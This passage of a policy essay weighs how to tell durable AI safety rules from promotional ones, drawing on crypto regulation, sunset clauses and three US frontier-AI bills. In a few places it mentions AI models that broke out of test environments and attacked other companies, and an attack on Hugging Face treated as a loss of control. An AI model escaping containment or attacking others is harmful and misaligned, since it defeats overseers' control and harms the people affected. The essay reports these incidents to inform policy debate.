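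The incidents of 2026 have weakened Leicht's argument. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what anyone thinks AI companies are worth, so advocates can now cite events as well as forecasts. They are still vulnerable to the argument when they warn of risks that nobody has yet seen, such as a permanent loss of human control.

A crash might also produce the wrong kind of rule. Japan and the Bahamas both wrote laws against the particular way customers had lost money, and an AI crash would mainly expose financial abuses. Ramzanali's proposals mostly address such abuses and the economic damage from a crash. He wants Congress to restrict deals in which a company invests in a customer that then buys its products, to prosecute fraud, and to expand unemployment insurance. He also proposes a new agency to regulate AI and digital markets, which could take on safety if Congress directed it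 to. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* argues that talk of catastrophe distracts policymakers from the bubble. That argument would be more persuasive after a crash and could reduce support for safety testing.

International rivalry could add to the pressure. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that China might benefit in the long term if the American boom ended. Companies short of money could cite this prospect when asking for relief from safety rules.

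### Does fear inflate AI rules?

In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Grady and Castro argue that exaggerated fear is the main danger. They describe a four-stage "tech panic cycle". Alarmists first raise fears about a new tool while few people know it. Politicians and journalists then spread the fears until they peak. The fears subside as the public becomes familiar with the tool, and the alarmists move on to something newer. Newspapers once blamed novels for suicides and jazz for murder, and in 1942 an American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings. Grady and Castro conclude that governments should pause new rules aimed at generative AI until the panic fades.

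Grady and Castro's examples are books, recorded music and films, which all proved far less harmful than critics had feared. A list of false alarms is as selective as a list of failed crypto licences. Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit, for example, warned early about crypto firms and was later proved right. A panic can also contain a reasonable complaint. The musicians' union ended its recording ban when it won royalties for its members, and Grady and Castro accept that the composer John Philip Sousa, an early critic of recorded music, raised a legitimate question about copyright.

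AI laws have not developed as one would expect in a panic. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and the EU and South Korea delayed duties or fines. Fear may still distort the details of a rule. Grady and Castro are right that people who promote alarm can gain money and influence from it, but companies that oppose rules have a financial interest too.

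### Do rivalry and promotion weaken them?

The AI Now Institute sees a distortion in the opposite direction. It argues that American officials came to treat regulation as an obstacle to growth and to beating China, a change that began late in Joe Biden's term and grew much stronger under Donald Trump. The EU has moved the same way, for example by withdrawing a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. The institute also criticises the British and American safety institutes for developing their testing standards with AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Deregulation Agenda Has Helped Create an AI Bubble* also blames American deregulation for inflating the market.

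Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and disputes the three benefits its supporters expect. The first is a lasting technological lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is faster innovation, but Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. The third is greater security, but weaker oversight makes it easier for enemies to use AI for disinformation or bioweapons, and harder for anyone to control more advanced systems.

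The claim about innovation is the least secure of Abiri's rebuttals because, as Abiri notes, much of the research on it concerns environmental rules. Malta's demanding licence and New York's BitLicense both drove crypto firms away, although Dufouleur's results suggest that some regulation helps markets. Supporters of the race can also argue that a lead of a few months might be decisive if AI can speed up AI research. But a system that improves that quickly would also leave less time to notice a fault, which strengthens the case for testing it.

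The record of 2024 and 2025 fits this position better than the theory of panic. In 2026, however, Britain increased AISI's funding, a US House committee voted unanimously to give the American centre a legal basis, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had once opposed. Rivalry weakened safety rules most when the harm was hypothetical, and less once officials had incidents to respond to.

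### Is hype a chance to legislate?

Excitement may also give governments a rare opportunity to act. Peters and Hogwood's findings fit this view. So do the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers wrote largely during the boom and which took effect on time. Britain's institute, founded during the excitement of 2023, was still useful in 2026.

Speed has costs as well. Governments that legislate early, as Estonia did for crypto, have few results from other countries to study.

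Hendrix (2026) interviewed Ramzanali for *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*. Ramzanali sees the opportunity for reform in a crash rather than a boom, because companies might then have less money and influence to resist it. But legislators in a hurry tend to shelve reforms that take time to work out, so he wants Congress to start debating them now.

Japan's tighter custody rules and California's SB 53 did follow careful preparation, but neither government was dealing with an economic crisis at the time. Members of Congress facing mass unemployment and failing lenders might have little attention left for testing AI models, even with a bill already drafted.

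## How to tell a durable AI safety rule from a promotional one

Officials have to approve or reject a draft law before they can know whether it will still be enforced in ten years. The crypto and AI cases suggest seven questions they could answer from the draft, its budget and the regulator's record. The answer to each would have been misleading in at least one case, so the questions are better for finding a draft's weak points than for scoring it.

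### Purpose and trigger

A government that wants to prevent harm will measure something other than the number of firms it attracts. The best evidence of its aim is in the duties the draft rule gives the regulator and the targets the regulator must report against. When Malta announced its AI certificate, the minister's target was a high international ranking for the country's AI programme. Speeches are weaker evidence, since Malta's ministers courted the crypto industry while the law required the regulator to refuse anyone who might endanger investors, and most of the firms left. Estonia's first crypto licence would easily have passed this test because it came out of an anti-money-laundering reform, yet it let in more than a thousand firms with few checks.

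A good rule also covers companies based on something that an inspector can measure and that has a known connection with the harm. Japan's limit on coins stored online meets both conditions, since thieves had emptied an online wallet at Coincheck. Malta's AI certificate meets neither, because its definition of AI was very broad. Computing power, the usual basis for coverage in frontier AI laws, is measurable but only a rough guide to danger, an objection Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. This test would have counted unfairly against the EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, which responded to a real harm as well as a scandal in the news.

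### Power and capacity to refuse

The most useful test is whether the regulator can turn a company away and has ever done so. An official should check the legal grounds for refusal, the number of past refusals, and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Estonia refused only about 5% of applications in 2018, while Singapore has licensed about one applicant in eight. But a Singaporean exchange failed while operating under a temporary exemption, so the official should also ask who may do business while waiting for a decision. The test does not work for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which cannot refuse anything but has still found dangerous capabilities and warned the prime minister about them.

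The power to refuse approval has little effect without enough staff to use it, as Estonia's four supervisors found in 2018. Frontier AI involves far fewer companies, roughly five according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which argues that a compulsory test before release binds developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. The American testing centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year, or about $2 million for each of those five. For AI, the number of firms per official is therefore less informative than whether officials can finish a test before the developer wants to release the model. Having enough staff does not guarantee careful decisions, as the European review of Malta's financial regulator found.

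### Independence, funding and publication

Separating promotion from supervision is the safeguard the cases support least. New York's financial regulator does both and still fines large crypto firms, and no published case shows Malta's digital authority excusing a firm's failings. A more specific warning sign is when the same experts advise a company and assess its product, as they do in the Maltese authority's sandbox. An official could also ask whether the regulator's budget or its director's next job depends on how many firms come to the jurisdiction.

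A statute and a secure source of money make a body harder to close, which is consistent with Lewis's research on agency survival. New York funds its crypto team by charging the companies it supervises, so the team does not compete each year with schools and hospitals for state money. Judging bodies by whether they have a statute would have underrated AISI, which has none but survived the abolition of its parent department, and overrated the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed despite having its own law.

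The last question is whether the regulator must publish its findings by a fixed date, and who decides what to leave out. CAISSI had no such duty, so its reports could stop without anyone breaking a law. But publication does not help if nobody acts on it. Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit had publicly warned about the gap in supervision that later hurt Zondacrypto's customers.

### Why some reforms last

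The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major reforms after Congress passed them. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), he argued that a reform's survival depends less on its popularity when it passes than on how it changes politics afterwards. A law can break up the institutions that sustained the old policy, and it can prompt companies and other groups to make investments that they would lose if Congress reversed the law.

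A 1978 law phased out government control of airline fares and routes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set them, closed at the end of 1984. Airlines that missed the old protection had no agency to ask for it, and they had built networks around hub airports to suit the new competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many exemptions in return for lower rates, but the congressional committees that granted exemptions kept their power and gradually added new ones. A 1996 farm law cut the link between subsidies and crop prices but did not weaken the farm lobby or its allies in Congress. When prices fell two years later, Congress sent farmers emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored much of the link.

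AI safety rules are hard to protect because the people who benefit most will never know that they avoided an accident. Lawmakers can still give other groups a reason to defend a rule. For example, exchanges that have paid to meet New York's crypto requirements would lose an advantage if the state opened its market to everyone. A law that requires outside verification of AI models would create an industry of verifiers with a reason to lobby for it, and a right to sue would give victims and their lawyers a stake in the law too.

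Verifiers might also defend a pointless test because they earn money from it. A government testing office avoids that problem but has fewer defenders when someone proposes to cut its budget, so the more independent arrangement may also be more fragile. Patashnik's examples are only a loose guide, since most of the reforms he studied took privileges away from established groups, whereas AI rules put new duties on a growing industry.

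### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires somebody to examine the law by a set date but leaves it in force. Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates suit newly discovered risks, because legislators can act on limited information and decide again once they know more.

The record of sunset clauses is mixed. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, requiring legislators to review state agencies periodically or let them lapse, and about three dozen states had one within five years. Richard Kearney surveyed the results in *Sunset* (1990) and found that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended their laws. The reviews took up much of legislators' time.

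Expiry dates have not reliably removed laws passed in a panic. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because politicians could not agree on terms. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did expire on schedule in 2004, after control of Congress had passed to the other party. In both cases the outcome depended heavily on who held power when the law was due to expire.

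An expiry date for a whole AI safety law would make its supporters win a second vote, perhaps when the public had lost interest and nothing had yet gone wrong. A review clause is safer because the law stays in force unless opponents find the votes to repeal it. Expiry dates fit better on powers that officials use against a single company, since an emergency order can stay in force after the reason for it has passed. Neither kind of clause is certain to take effect on schedule, because a legislature can always change the date, as the EU did with its high-risk AI requirements.

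### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
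|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan; Jay Obernolte led the July version | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer |
| Status | Trahan has revised the July bill | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
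| How officials could stop a model | Emergency order (July text) | Refuse approval for release | Block its release, or issue an emergency order |

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena reported that month that none of the 11 bills in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control. President Trump could still veto any that pass.

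All three are mainly about preventing harm. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cite models that broke out of test environments and attacked other companies. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself". Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte said the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophe and also keep the United States the global leader in AI.

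Enthusiasm could affect decisions under the July bill more directly through its definition of adequate precautions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. The more a verifier believes a company's forecasts of medical breakthroughs or economic growth, the more danger it could accept. In a boom, when such forecasts are most optimistic, the same model might pass more easily.

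The July bill's triggers are measurable. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties increase with a developer's revenue and three-year spending on AI. The heaviest duties apply to companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion. The spending test could cover a company that earns too little to count as large under California's law. The bill also counts any "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident, so it would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover.

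The Commerce Department would have to review these thresholds at least every two years and publish its reasons, but it could only raise them. If smaller models became as dangerous as today's largest, officials could not cover them without a new law. The department would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans every year and could tighten or loosen them.

The MONITOR Act has the strongest power to refuse on paper, because no developer could release an advanced model without approval. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards, and evaluators would test them before the developer used them internally and before release. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three.

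The July FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, although the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. These limits would protect developers from an official who acts on a rumour, but the bill would also bar every other federal body from restricting a model on the same grounds.

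Funding is the July bill's weakest point. None of the nine sections in Trahan's summary covers it. The June draft that the bill came from would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong, points out that the July text did not mention the centre and gave nearly all the work to a new under secretary.

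Hashim and colleagues mention no budget for any of the three proposals. The SAFE AI Act would probably need the most officials, because they would work inside the companies. The other two would leave much of the testing to private organisations that would still need supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology thought a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent while there were only about five developers to assess.

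Private verifiers would have the same conflict of interest as Malta's agents, who screened the clients that paid them. The FRONTIER Act's July text has better protection against this. To get a licence, an applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry. It would lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent. But developers would still hire their own verifiers, and with only about five possible customers, each customer would have a lot of influence.

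None of the proposals separates promotion from supervision, since the Commerce Department's main job is to help American business. All three would give the new regulator a basis in statute. The July FRONTIER Act requires developers to publish their safety plans and a redacted version of each year's compliance audit. But it gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act promise more transparency from developers, and Schiff wants independent monitors to report the risks they find.

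The revised FRONTIER Act drops what may have been the bill's greatest threat to durable regulation. The July version would have stopped states from requiring frontier developers to publish safety information, undergo audits or report incidents. If Congress had then neglected the new federal office, as it has neglected the testing centre, the country could have lost working state laws and been left with an unenforced federal one. Under the revised bill, developers would still have duties in California and New York if the federal regulator ran out of money.

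The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after signing. If a president signed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029, when the next president takes office. The new administration could inherit an agency that had not yet enforced anything or won any allies. Starting some duties earlier, such as incident reports and access for evaluators, would give the agency a record to defend.

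### The September 2026 pact

The voluntary safety pact that Trump asked AI companies to follow in September 2026 does badly on most of the questions. It is not a law, and it gives no official power to refuse a model. No method of monitoring had been announced by early November, so outsiders could not tell what would count as success, and CAISSI was poorly equipped to check. The White House was also promoting the industry.

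The administration's informal approach has had some effect. Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June executive order that asked developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. The White House force on "super intelligence" has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A company may find it risky to ignore a president who takes an interest, even without a legal obligation, but that pressure could end if a new president takes office or the current one loses interest.

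The voluntary commitments that leading developers signed at the White House in July 2023 suggest how companies behave when nobody checks. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched them. The average score was a little over half of the possible marks overall, but 17% for protecting the files that contain a trained model. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but the public had no way to know. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, argued that only legislation could require independent monitors at every company.

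A pledge can still make a later law easier to pass. California and New York required the largest developers to have the safety frameworks that companies had promised at the Seoul summit. The requirement was easier to pass because the companies had already agreed to it and some had written the documents. If the September pact leads developers to hire competent auditors, Congress could later require this and decide who chooses the auditor.

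### Limits of the questions

The questions come from the same cases that illustrate them, so their fit with those cases does not confirm them. A fair test would use laws from other fields, such as online gambling or drones. One group of researchers would answer the questions using only documents from before each law passed, and another would judge how well regulators enforced the law ten years later. Until someone does this, the questions about refusal and capacity deserve the most weight, because they pick out the clearest failure, Estonia's, and there is an obvious reason they should matter. But they would not have revealed the main problem in the Bahamas, where the regulator could not see where FTX had sent customers' money.

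A rule can be both promotional and sound. Malta's crypto licence was part of an advertising campaign, and Britain wanted prestige from the Bletchley summit as well as safety. Officials who reject a proposal because a minister boasts about it may lose a good rule. The boasting may even help a policy last, because a minister who has promised the world's best testing body will find it embarrassing to close it.

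A lasting rule can also be a bad one. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers to be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and feared that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. A company might comply with such a law for decades and defend it against every amendment. The law would then meet all of Patashnik's conditions for survival while leaving the public with the wrong rule.
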